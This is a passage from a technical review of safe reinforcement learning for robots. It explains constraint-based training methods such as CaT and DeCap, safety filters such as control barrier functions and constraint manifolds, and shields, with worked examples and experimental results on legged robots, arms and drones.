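| Anymal B | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Anymal C | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Atlas | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

All the policies met these limits. Between robots, the engineers retuned only the reward weight on torque and adapted some limits, such as how high to lift the feet, to each robot's size and shape.

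Kim and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy under the constraints, using information that is known exactly only in simulation, such as the friction of the ground. They then trained a "student" policy, which runs on the robot, to copy the teacher's actions using only the robot's own sensors. The student's training has no cost term, so it stays within the limits only to the extent that it copies the teacher well.

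The policy seems to have transferred well to the real Raibo, which climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. In the 25 minutes of outdoor data, the costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque. These are the three limits that the joint sensors can check directly. Kim and colleagues give no hardware figure for body contact, the limit that would register a fall or a knock to the trunk. They also ran Mini-cheetah outdoors but did not report its costs, and they tested the other five robots only in simulation.

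The comparison with penalties is more mixed than it looks in the table. On Raibo, a controller trained with twelve hand-tuned reward terms followed speed commands better than the constrained one, with an error of 0.359 against 0.498. The constrained controller's error fell to 0.367 when Kim and colleagues trained it with a reward formula similar to the other controller's. Constraints had a clear advantage when the researchers moved both set-ups, without retuning, to Anymal C, which weighs twice as much. The constrained controller still walked well, but the other tracked its commands poorly and held its legs in odd positions, because the same penalty weights now multiplied quantities of a different size.

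### Losing future reward

IPO and P3O need an estimate of every cost, usually from additional neural networks. Constraints as Terminations, or CaT, which Chane-Sane and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs none. When the robot breaches a limit, the program scales down all the reward from that step onwards by a factor of 1 − δ, where

δ = max over i of [ pᵢ × min(cᵢ / mᵢ, 1) ]

This δ is unrelated to the trust region. TheTERM cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it doesn't. The number mᵢ is a moving average of the largest excess in recent batches, and pᵢ, usually written p_max, is the greatest share of future reward that a breach of limit i can remove.

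Solo-12's torque limit is 3 newton-metres. If the largest recent excess was 2 newton-metres and p_max is 0.25, a knee that reaches 4 newton-metres exceeds the limit by 1 newton-metre, or half the largest recent excess. δ is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5 percent of its future reward. After ten such steps, it keeps 0.875¹⁰, or about 26 percent.

Mathematically, this is the same as ending the run with probability δ at each step, which explains the name. However, the simulated robot keeps walking with less reward at stake, so the learner still gets data on how to recover from a breach.

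The scaling works only if rewards are positive. Raibo's reward terms are never positive, so a policy trained on them would learn to breach its limits as early as possible to avoid later losses. Adding a constant to every step's reward fixes this.

Under CaT, a breach removes a share of future reward instead of a fixed number of points. With δ at 0.125, a breach is still worthwhile if it raises later reward by more than about 14 percent. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_max to 1 for the limits that the robot should never break, which covered the force on the feet and knee or trunk collisions. A collision is either present or absent, so it normally removes all future reward, and the robot cannot make up for it later. For the other limits, they raised p_max from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which gives the robot room to experiment while it is still unskilled.

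Because of the division by mᵢ, a small excess late in training draws the same penalty as a large one did at the start. δ therefore measures how bad a breach is compared with other recent breaches, not how much harm it would do to a gear. CaT also has no budget for breaches. The engineer chooses the limit in newton-metres but can't specify that the robot may exceed it, say, 2.5 percent of the time, so the breach rate is whatever results from training.

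*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which applies CaT to a legged robot that also handles objects, points out that because δ depends on the maximum over all limits, breaking several limits at the same step raises it no more than breaking the worst one alone. A robot that is overloading one knee gets no further penalty for overloading the other to the same degree. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) treats the same property as an advantage, because engineers can add limits without retuning existing ones. Both observations are correct, but the first is more worrying for damage, because the penalty doesn't reflect the additional harm when a second part breaks.

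### CaT on Solo-12

Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared methods on flat ground in simulation, training each one four times from different random starts. CaT earned an average reward of 682.9 and had at least one joint over the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. N-P3O, their own reproduction of P3O with later improvements, earned 593.2 and was over the limit 8 percent of the time. A third method, which ended all future reward whenever any limit was breached, earned nothing. Reward was also zero when all the limits applied at full strength from the start. The N-P3O figures come from the inventors of CaT, who had to turn some of N-P3O's constraints back into rewards before it would learn at all.

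They then ran two versions of the CaT policy on the real Solo-12 without further training. In one, the robot earned reward for following speed commands, and in the other, following them to within a tolerance was a constraint. The table shows how often the robot got over each obstacle and how much of the time any joint's torque exceeded 3 newton-metres, for 40 attempts per obstacle and version.

| Obstacle | Success, speed as reward | Time over limit | Success, speed as constraint | Time over limit |
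|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The average torque breach rate of the first version was the same on the real robot as in the flat-ground simulation. This is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can still comply with a torque limit on hardware, although motion-capture cameras, not the robot's own sensors, supplied its map of the terrain. The second version usually climbed the stairs sideways, which the first often did not, but it spent more than three times as long over the torque limit on average. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that a robot with a constraint on its task is more likely to explore unsafe behaviour to satisfy it.

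### A task made only of constraints

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) goes further than that second version by setting the reward to zero and describing the whole task as a list of limits, each with its own multiplier. The multipliers serve as reward weights, rising for limits the policy keeps missing and falling for those it meets easily.

Ishihara and colleagues trained Sony's Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic, wheeled legs, to stand up from a random pose without damaging itself. The limits required every joint to finish very close to its target and the body to be level at the end. The robot also could not fall over, touch the floor with its body, or turn its hips faster than 2 radians per second. Policies trained with five hand-designed rewards all failed to reach the upright pose in simulation, though the researchers don't rule out that another reward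 could work. A policy trained with constraints alone succeeded, and the real robot then stood up from all 19 poses they tried, without further training.

The limits conflicted with each other. Adding the limit on hip speed cut the average peak speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, but raised the share of time the body was on the floor from 0.1 to 1 percent. With all five kinds of limit in place, that share was 0.6 percent, still above the target of zero. The multipliers produced a reasonable compromise between the limits but did not enforce them all as hard constraints.

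CaT failed to learn this task, and so did PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Ishihara and colleagues attribute these failures to limits, such as the one on pose, that apply only at the final step and so give no signal before then. They succeeded with a learner that estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. Their approach doesn't suit open-ended tasks such as "walk as fast as possible", which have no natural limit to satisfy.

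### Humanoids, acrobatics and arms

Most of the early successes came from four-legged robots, which are relatively hard to tip over. In *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) divided a back-flip into standing, sitting, jumping, flying and landing, with separate rewards for each. Every stage had the same limits on body contact and on joint angle, speed and torque, each with a threshold of 0.025. A real four-legged Go1 performed the flip, but the humanoid Unitree H1 did so only in simulation.

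In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, became less stable as they added constraints of the kind that work on quadrupeds. They think this is because far fewer policies can satisfy all the limits on two legs. They kept only two constraints, on energy use and left-right symmetry, and enforced them with multipliers. For comparison, they also trained policies with an ordinary energy penalty, trying nine weights. Low weights saved little energy, high weights made the robot fall, and none gave a good compromise. On the real robot, the penalty-trained policy used about 2.3 times as much energy as the constrained one.

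ECO's comparison of algorithms doesn't match Kim and colleagues' result. P3O met both limits, but more slowly than the multiplier method, while IPO either missed the energy limit or met it with an overcautious policy that couldn't keep walking as long. Part of the reason may be that ECO's IPO formula has no moving threshold. ECO also barely addresses damage directly. Its energy cost is torque multiplied by joint speed, so a motor that strains without moving adds nothing to that cost while it heats up. Self-collisions and foot forces above 50 newtons, which could break something, remained penalties in the reward.

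Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, constrained a full-size set of joint quantities on the Unitree G1 humanoid. Their method, DeCap, extends CaT in two ways. It gives the arms much tighter limits than the legs, for example 4 newton-metres of torque against 20. It also starts to remove future reward before the robot reaches a limit. Between 70 and 100 percent of the limit,

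δ = p_max × [1 − (1 − u)²]

where u rises from 0 to 1 across that range. A leg joint at 17 newton-metres is at 85 percent of its limit, so u is 0.5. With p_max at 0.25, the policy loses about 19 percent of its future reward on a step that breaks no rule.

In simulation, DeCap exceeded its limits on joint acceleration and on abrupt command changes in 0.10 to 0.16 percent of time steps. The runner-up used well-chosen smoothness penalties in its reward instead of constraints. Its breach rates were 0.15 to 0.31 percent, lower than CaT's on three of the four measures and lower than those of a version of IPO, also on three. The test put CaT at a disadvantage by applying the loose leg limits to the whole body, so CaT was not trained to meet the tight arm limits. Even on the legs, though, CaT and the penalties performed about equally well. On the real G1, DeCap roughly halved arm acceleration compared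 with the penalties, but the legs improved only slightly. Panchal and colleagues report no breach rates for torque, and they based their limits on the motions of an ordinary walking policy, not on the strength of the parts. Their results are therefore more about smooth motion, which probably reduces wear, than about preventing breakage.

CaT has also been used recently for legged robots with arms. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) distinguishes torque limits, which a simulator can enforce by capping the torque, from limits on the force of the ground against a foot, which depends on how the robot lands. The policy has to learn to keep that force low, and the paper uses CaT for this. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CaT for a legged robot meant to work on the Moon. It acknowledges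 that CaT covers only special cases of the CMDP, but considers these enough for most robot control.

### Fewer weights to tune

Limits with physical units are easier to set than penalty weights, as the trotting comparison showed. These methods also leave the engineer fewer weights to tune. Kim and colleagues needed three reward terms, while five earlier walking controllers had six to fourteen. If a motor's data sheet changes, the engineer changes one number and can leave the other limits as they are.

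Engineers still have to tune t and α in IPO, p_max in CaT, and the step size β in the Lagrangian method. DeCap is sensitive to the point at which it starts to remove reward. When Panchal and colleagues moved that point from 70 to 50 percent of the limit, training collapsed, and the breach rate for arm acceleration rose from 0.10 to 3.5 percent. Still, one set of values can often serve many limits and robots, as it did for Kim and colleagues, whereas each penalty needs its own weight. The runner-up in Panchal and colleagues' comparison suggests that carefully tuned penalties can reach similar breach rates, so on present evidence the main benefit of constraints is less work for engineers rather than fewer breaches.

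### No guarantee during or after training

None of these methods protects a robot while it learns. A multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its cost limit, a moving threshold initially allows whatever cost the policy incurs, and a policy trained with CaT learns from violating the constraints. Kim and colleagues say they did not try to make exploration safe, because their robots explored in a simulator. The same training on a real robot would begin with a long series of falls.

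A trained policy offers only statistical protection against damage. The evidence that it respects its limits is an average over the terrains, pushes and loads that the engineers thought to simulate, and that average can change in other conditions. Even among the obstacles that Chane-Sane and colleagues planned for, the share of time over the torque limit was about fourteen times higher on the platform than on the stairs.

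The multiplier, the barrier and δ also exist only in the training program. The robot carries only the trained network, which doesn't check its joint targets against any limit. If a hard kick puts Raibo in a position unlike any in simulation, the network still outputs target angles, even if they would overload a knee.

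## Safety layers that correct each command

A safety filter can catch such a command before it reaches the motors. The simplest filter is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit, as robot software does with effort limits. Clipping needs no model of the robot, but it works only when the limit applies to the command itself. A program can't tell from the command alone whether the robot's elbow will strike a table.

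Clipping joint speeds separately can make an arm hit an obstacle. Suppose an arm moves its hand along the edge of a table by turning its shoulder at 2 radians per second and its elbow at 1. If the shoulder's speed limit is 1.5, clipping slows the shoulder but not the elbow, so the hand leaves its path and may hit the edge. Slowing both joints by a quarter would keep the hand on its path.

The bounds can also depend on the joint's current speed. In *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2021), Liu, Tateo and colleagues cap a joint's acceleration at K(v_max − v), where v is its speed, v_max is its speed limit and K is a positive constant. With K at 10 per second and a limit of 2 radians per second, a joint turning at 1.5 radians per second may accelerate at up to 5 radians per second squared. At 2 it may not accelerate at all, and at 2.1 it has to slow down. The joint therefore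 approaches its speed limit gradually and doesn't overshoot.

### Predicting the effect of a command

For limits on the consequences of a command, the filter needs a prediction. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a safety layer that learns one from data:

next value ≈ c + gᵀa

Here c is the current value of the limited quantity, a is the command, and g is the sensitivity, or how much the quantity changes per unit of each part of the command. A small neural network computes g from the state, so the sensitivity can differ between a bent leg and a straight one. Within one state, though, the predicted value changes linearly with the command.

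This makes the correction easy to compute. The limit c_max divides all possible commands into two half-spaces with a flat boundary between them, one allowed and one forbidden. The layer leaves an allowed command alone and moves a forbidden one to the nearest point on the boundary:

a* = a − max(0, (c + gᵀa − c_max) / gᵀg) g

For example, a joint might have a torque limit of 10 newton-metres, a current torque of 8 and a sensitivity g of 2. If the policy proposes a command of 1.5, the predicted torque is 8 + 2 × 1.5 = 11, which is 1 over the limit. The safety layer divides this excess by gᵀg, which is 4, and multiplies the result by g to get 0.5. It subtracts 0.5 from the command, leaving 1.0, which brings the predicted torque down to the limit of 10.

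With several joints, the layer makes the largest cuts to the commands of the joints that affect the quantity most. If a second joint has a sensitivity of 1 and the policy proposes commands of 1.5 for the first joint and 1 for the second, the predicted torque is 12. The layer reduces the commands to 0.7 and 0.6, cutting the first by twice as much as the second.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two, a ball chased a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena without touching the walls. For each task, they trained the sensitivity network on 1,000 episodes of random commands, then trained a policy ten times from different random starts. With the safety layer, neither the ball nor the spaceship crossed a boundary in any of the forty runs.

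For comparison, the researchers penalised policies for coming too close to a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and all six led to many breaches. The best width also differed from task to task. In the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

The comparison is slightly biased against penalties, because the researchers varied the width of the zone but tried only one penalty size for the ball and one for the spaceship. The count of zero excludes the random episodes, which ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. On a real robot, each of those crossings could be a collision. Dalal and colleagues suggest setting the limit below the dangerous value and having a fallback controller take over when the robot reaches that limit.

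### Slowing down near a limit

A robot with inertia can't stop in one step, so it has to slow down before it reaches a limit. Control barrier functions build this into the condition that each command must meet. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method. The engineer writes a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, the condition is

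ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may use up its margin, but only at a rate proportional to what is left.

For a joint angle, h can be the distance to the end of the joint's range. If α is 5 per second, a joint 0.2 radians from the end may move towards it at up to 1 radian per second. At 0.02 radians, the maximum is 0.1 radians per second. At the limit the joint has to stop, and beyond it the joint has to move back. Qian and colleagues' limit on how fast a motor warms has the same form. Some older versions of the method required ḣ to be at least zero everywhere, which is stricter than necessary because it prevents the robot from moving any closer to a limit.

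The filter then makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies the condition. With one barrier and no motor limits, the solution is a formula much like Dalal and colleagues' correction, except that an engineer derives the sensitivity from the robot's equations of motion.

Motors that take torque commands need an extra step, because a torque changes a joint's acceleration at once but its position only later. The engineer therefore sets a condition on the second derivative of h:

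ḧ ≥ −α₁h − α₂ḣ

Suppose α₁ is 25 and α₂ is 10, and the joint is 0.2 radians from its limit and approaching it at 1 radian per second. The right-hand side is −5 + 10 = 5, so the joint has to brake at 5 radians per second squared or more. If it brakes at the minimum rate the condition allows at each moment, it slows smoothly and never crosses the limit.

Ames and colleagues used conditions of this kind to guide the feet of a simulated two-legged robot, DURUS, across stepping stones, where missing by a few centimetres can cause a fall. They placed two circles so that a foot staying inside one and outside the other would land on the stone. The simulated robot met both conditions throughout its walk.

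### Choosing only among allowed motions

Another approach changes what the policy's output means, so that every output is an allowed motion. Suppose an arm has to keep a tool at a fixed height. Turning the shoulder at 1 radian per second raises the tool at 0.4 metres per second, and turning the elbow at the same speed raises it at 0.2. The height stays the same only if the elbow turns backwards twice as fast as the shoulder turns forwards. The policy can therefore output a single number, u, and the program sets the shoulder speed to u and the elbow speed to −2u, which keeps the height fixed for any value of u.

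Mathematicians call the set of motions that leave the height unchanged a null space, and the set of positions that satisfy the constraint a constraint manifold. Liu, Tateo and colleagues' method, ATACOM, generalises this idea to limits that the robot must stay within, such as the end of a joint's range. It adds a variable μ for the remaining margin and requires the joint and μ to change together. For a single joint with speed commands, one version of the method gives

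joint speed = u × βμ / √(1 + β²μ²)

where β is a positive constant. If β is 10, a joint 0.2 radians from its limit moves at 89 percent of the speed the policy requests. At 0.02 radians, it moves at 20 percent. With more joints, the arm can also slide along a limit.

A low β slows the robot even when it is not near the limit. In one simulated test, a robot with a β of 0.3 avoided every collision but was too slow to reach its target in time. A high β leaves most commands almost unchanged, but the allowed motions change so sharply near the limit that the robot needs a faster control loop.

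In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a real KUKA arm with seven joints. The arm had to hit a puck into the opposite goal of an air-hockey table. Twenty-one limits kept its joints within their ranges and prevented its mallet, elbow and shoulder from hitting the table. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87 percent of its shots in simulation but only 12 percent on the real table. After another 3,000 shots of training on the real arm, which took about 24 hours, the success rate rose to 71 percent, compared with 30 percent for a conventional motion planner. The largest breach of any limit in the evaluations was close to zero.

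This is good evidence that a learner can improve on real hardware while the arm stays within hard position limits. But those limits did not cover gear load or the force of the mallet's impact, so the experiment provides little evidence about damage from those causes.

### Knowledge and guarantees

The methods differ in what the engineer has to know about the robot and in what that knowledge buys.

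| Method | What the engineer needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | A limit on the command | The command stays within its limit, whatever its effects |
| Learned safety layer | A measurement of the limited quantity, and data from varied commands | The next value meets the limit if the prediction is right and at most one limit requires a correction |
| Control barrier function | The equations of motion, and a barrier that the motors can enforce | The robot stays within the limit indefinitely if the model is right and the filter acts continuously |
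| Constraint manifold | Smooth formulas for the limits, and the equations of motion or an accurate tracking controller | The same, and bounded disturbances cause only bounded breaches |

Real controllers send commands at intervals, so small breaches can occur even with a perfect model. In a simulated air-hockey task with the correct speed limit, Liu and colleagues still found breaches in 0.1 percent of episodes. They attribute most of these to the control rate of 50 commands a second and to errors in following the commanded speed.

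### Safe now, trapped later

A command can keep the robot within a limit at the next step but make a later breach unavoidable. The joint that was 0.2 radians from its limit and moving at 1 radian per second had to brake at 5 radians per second squared. If its motor can brake at only 2 radians per second squared, the joint needs 0.25 radians to stop, so it will cross the limit whatever the filter does.

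One remedy is to start correcting earlier. Dalal and colleagues had their layer act when the spaceship came within 0.05 units of a wall, in a corridor 1 unit wide. That margin was enough for their spaceship, but a heavier or faster machine would need a larger one.

A better remedy is to include the stopping distance in the barrier:

h = distance to the limit − v² / 2b

where b is the hardest braking the motor can deliver. With b at 2, the joint may move at no more than about 0.89 radians per second when it is 0.2 radians from the limit. Ames and colleagues extend this to other evasive manoeuvres, such as swerving. The engineer chooses a manoeuvre and defines h as the smallest margin the robot would have while carrying it out. For some machines, this has an exact formula. For others, a program has to simulate the manoeuvre, which becomes expensive for robots with many joints. Shields also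 check whether the robot can still avoid damage later.

Obstacles that move on their own are even harder to handle. The manifold method keeps the robot within its limits at each step but can't rule out that moving obstacles will eventually trap it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a plain-language account by the method's inventors, compares this to a prey animal that dodges every predator at each moment but ends up surrounded.

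### Limits that conflict

Dalal and colleagues' formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. In the example with two joints, it changed the commands from 1.5 and 1 to 0.7 and 0.6. If another limit requires the first command to be at least 0.9, the correction breaches it. A program that applies both limits together would return 0.9 and 0.2. If a further limit requires the second command to be at least 0.5, no command satisfies all three.

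Dalal and colleagues suggest merging related limits, for example by treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as one quantity. This works for walls, but there is no natural way to merge a torque limit with a collision limit. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) extends the safety layer to several agents and proposes a way to handle cases where no correction satisfies every limit.

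The engineer can also decide in advance which requirement to relax when requirements conflict. Ames and colleagues allow the robot to miss its target when reaching it would break a limit. *Null space based efficient reinforcement learning with hierarchical safety constraints* describes a ranking in which joint limits and obstacle avoidance come first and the learned policy controls only the motions that remain. Its tests so far have been in simulation. Neither approach helps when two essential damage limits conflict. The robot needs a fallback controller for such situations, or has to avoid them.

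The manifold method has the same problem. It requires that the robot never be at more limits at once than it has independent motor inputs. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues had a robot cross a plane among ten obstacles that could move as fast as it did. The robot reached its target without a collision in only 90 percent of runs, even when it knew the obstacles' exact speeds. The researchers say the collisions happened when several limits applied at once and no command could satisfy them all.

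### Errors in the model

If the true sensitivity in the torque example is 3, not 2, the corrected command of 1.0 produces 11 newton-metres, which is over the limit. The engineer can allow for this error by setting a stricter working limit, such as 9. The layer then cuts the command to 0.5, and the true torque is 9.5.

Choosing a margin is difficult because a low prediction error does not guarantee that the safety layer will work well. Dalal and colleagues also trained the sensitivity network on episodes that repeated a single random command throughout. Its predictions became more accurate on such data, but the safety layer worked less well. They conclude that varied commands matter more than a low prediction error.

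Liu and colleagues compared the learned layer with their own manifold method on a simulated arm with three joints. The layer failed to learn the joint speed limits properly, and the limits it did learn were too restrictive for a good policy. The manifold method had an advantage because it was given a perfect model of the arm. Still, the comparison suggests that a layer that can keep a ball away from a wall may have trouble keeping an arm's joints within their limits.

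Methods that start from equations of motion also depend on how accurate those equations are. In the simulated air-hockey task, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues gave the program maximum joint speeds between 50 and 150 percent of the true value. When the maximum was too low, the arm hit the puck more slowly but generally breached fewer limits. When it was too high, the program commanded speeds that the arm couldn't reach. A tracking controller clipped them to the true maximum, and breaches increased.

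The same researchers prove that if the errors are bounded, the breach is too. In simple cases, the breach is at most the largest disturbance divided by the strength of the term that pulls the robot back to the manifold. If an unexpected motion of up to 0.1 radians per second disturbs a joint and the strength is 10 per second, the joint exceeds its limit by at most 0.01 radians. But engineers can't raise the strength indefinitely. In the 2021 simulations, when the controller updated only every 0.02 seconds, the correction dominated the policy's commands and the arm learned poorly.

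A badly suited filter can cause more violations than using no filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a simulated four-legged robot crossing uneven ground, with limits on its height and speed. An ordinary learner broke these limits about 1,900 times on average, and one with a control barrier function broke them about 17,500 times. The researchers were testing a rival method and set up the barrier themselves, so another barrier might have done better. But the result shows that a theoretical guarantee offers little protection when its assumptions fail.

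### Chattering

A filter can also make a robot shake. If the policy keeps driving towards a limit, the filter repeatedly pushes the robot back and the commands alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, found that chattering occurs even when the filter's model is very accurate. They warn that it can also cause breaches of the limit, because a model based on smooth motion may be wrong about rapid reversals. In a robot with gears, the reversals could add to wear.

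The researchers flew a small Crazyflie drone along a path that would have taken it beyond its position limits. An ordinary filter, which made the smallest possible change to the next command, kept the drone within the limits but made it swing back and forth by an average of 16.3 centimetres. When the filter instead minimised its changes across the next ten commands, it corrected earlier and more gently, and the swing fell to 3.6 centimetres. It changed 194 of 497 commands, up from 76, but the largest change was about a third smaller. In simulation, the longer horizon increased computing time by about 60 percent.

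An alternative is to penalise the filter for changing its commands abruptly. In the drone test, this roughly halved a measure of how fast the commands changed, while the ten-command filter cut it by 80 percent. The penalty also made the filter alter 299 commands, because it smooths rapid commands even when they are safe. In a walking robot, this smoothing could block a quick step that would prevent a fall.

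Cao and colleagues avoid abrupt switching by taking a weighted average of the policy's command and a fallback controller's command. The fallback has almost no weight far from a limit and full weight at the limit. Their method breached no limits in any of four simulated tasks, including the one with the four-legged robot, and ran at 50 commands a second on a real cart balancing a pole. However, it needs a reliable fallback controller, which is much harder to design for a legged robot in mid-stride than for a cart.

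## Shields that check whether damage can still be avoided

Suppose a robot arm is moving its hand towards a wall and must not cross a line just in front of it. The hand's maximum speed is 3 centimetres per step. At each step, the motor can raise or lower the speed by 1, and the hand then moves at the new speed. If the hand is 2 centimetres from the line and moving at 3 centimetres per step, it has not yet broken a limit, but it is certain to cross the line. Even under full braking, it moves 2 centimetres in the next step and 1 in the step after that.

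A shield is a safety filter that keeps the robot out of states from which it can no longer avoid damage. The safe set contains every state from which some sequence of commands keeps the robot within its damage limits indefinitely. The shield allows a command only if the next state is also in the safe set.

For this arm, a program can find the safe set by elimination. It lists every combination of speed and distance in whole centimetres, then removes those from which every command crosses the line. This first pass removes a speed of 2 at the line itself and a speed of 3 at 0 or 1 centimetres. Next, the program removes any state from which every command either crosses the line or leads to a state already removed. This eliminates a speed of 3 at 2 centimetres. Another pass removes nothing, so the remaining states are the safe set.

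If the hand is 5 centimetres from the line and moving at a speed of 2, the policy may slow down or hold its speed, but not speed up. A speed of 3 would leave the hand 2 centimetres from the line and unable to stop in time.

### Solving a game in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The engineer writes a safety specification in a formal language for rules about sequences of events, and supplies a coarse finite model of how the environment can respond to commands. A program combines the two into a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model permits, and the robot chooses a command. The robot wins if it never breaks the specification. The safe set contains the states from which the robot can win whatever the environment does. The program works out the allowed commands for each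 of these states before training starts.

In one of their examples, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. Each setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The resulting game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because as much as 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

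Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. With a shield, the car never hit a wall and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. They prove that their shield blocks a command only if some behaviour that fits the model could then lead to a breach. However, a coarse model allows some behaviours that the real robot will never meet, so the shield can still block harmless commands.

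### Allowing a small risk

This kind of shield blocks every command that has any chance of leading to damage. On wet stairs, that could rule out everything a legged robot might do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore proposed shields that allow small risks. The risk of a command is the probability of eventual damage if the robot carries it out and then acts as safely as possible:

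risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable risk from s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 0.01 when the robot has firm footing and 0.6 when it has just slipped. A long stride slips 10 percent of the time, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069. A short step slips 2 percent of the time and has a risk of about 0.022. Standing still has a risk of 0.01.

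*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that builds shields with a fixed risk threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks the long stride and allows the other two commands. After a slip, no command meets the threshold, so the shield allows only the least risky one.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold, which allows a command if δ × risk is no greater than the lowest risk available. With δ at 0.25, the robot may take up to four times the lowest risk. On firm footing, this again blocks only the long stride. After a slip, it blocks nothing, because the lowest risk is 0.6 and four times that is more than 1, the highest possible risk. Jansen and colleagues let the engineer prevent this by raising δ in critical states.

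Like a cap on breaches at each step, a threshold for each command does not limit the total risk. Each short step has a 1.2 percent chance of damaging the robot through a slip (0.02 × 0.6). If the robot regains its footing after each harmless slip, twenty short steps have a 21 percent chance of damaging it, even though the risk of each step is below the 5 percent threshold.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can both keep the total risk under a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their proof can be illustrated with a robot that starts work on one of two floors with equal probability and has a total risk limit of 0.5. On each floor, one reckless command would certainly wreck the robot. A policy that gives the reckless command on only one floor meets the limit, but one that gives it on both does not. When the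 policy is about to give the command on one floor, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), gets around this by requiring the policy to divide a risk budget among the possible outcomes in advance. The policy could assign a budget of 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5. The shield would then block the reckless command only on the second floor. The method extends *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which limits total risk when the relevant probabilities are known. According to the earlier paper, the shield enlarges the set of states and actions and may therefore slow learning.

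### Checking one continuation at a time

Tables of allowed commands are impractical for most robots. The state of a seven-joint arm includes an angle and a speed for each joint, or 14 numbers. With only ten possible values for each, the table would need 100 trillion rows. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes a safe set from the robot's equations of motion, but Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that this computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

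The alternative is to check only the robot's current state, by looking for one safe continuation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, do this with a model predictive safety filter. At every step, the filter plans a sequence of N commands, u₀ to u_N₋₁, that solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_policy‖

subject to two conditions. The plan must stay within every limit, and it must end in a terminal safe set, a small region where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The region might consist of states close to a stable standstill. If the policy's own command can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the filter finds no plan, the robot follows the rest of the previous one.

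This method needs only the small terminal set, not the whole safe set. But it treats a state as unsafe if the robot needs more than N steps to reach the terminal set, so a short horizon makes the filter block some safe actions.

### Moving only if the arm can brake

For an arm mounted on a fixed base, the simplest safe continuation is to stop. Every tenth of a second, the method in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) simulates the policy's next motion followed by braking to a standstill. If the simulation shows no collision or excessive torque, the arm carries out the motion. Otherwise, it brakes along the path from the previous simulation, which has already passed the check.

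They tested this on a simulated humanoid, ARMAR-6, whose two arms had eight seconds to reach as many targets as possible. Without the check, a trained policy reached 18.57 targets on average, but the robot collided with something in 64.8 percent of episodes. A policy trained and tested with the check caused no collisions and reached 16.08 targets. When the researchers calculated its reward from the planned motion instead of the measured motion, it reached 17.60.

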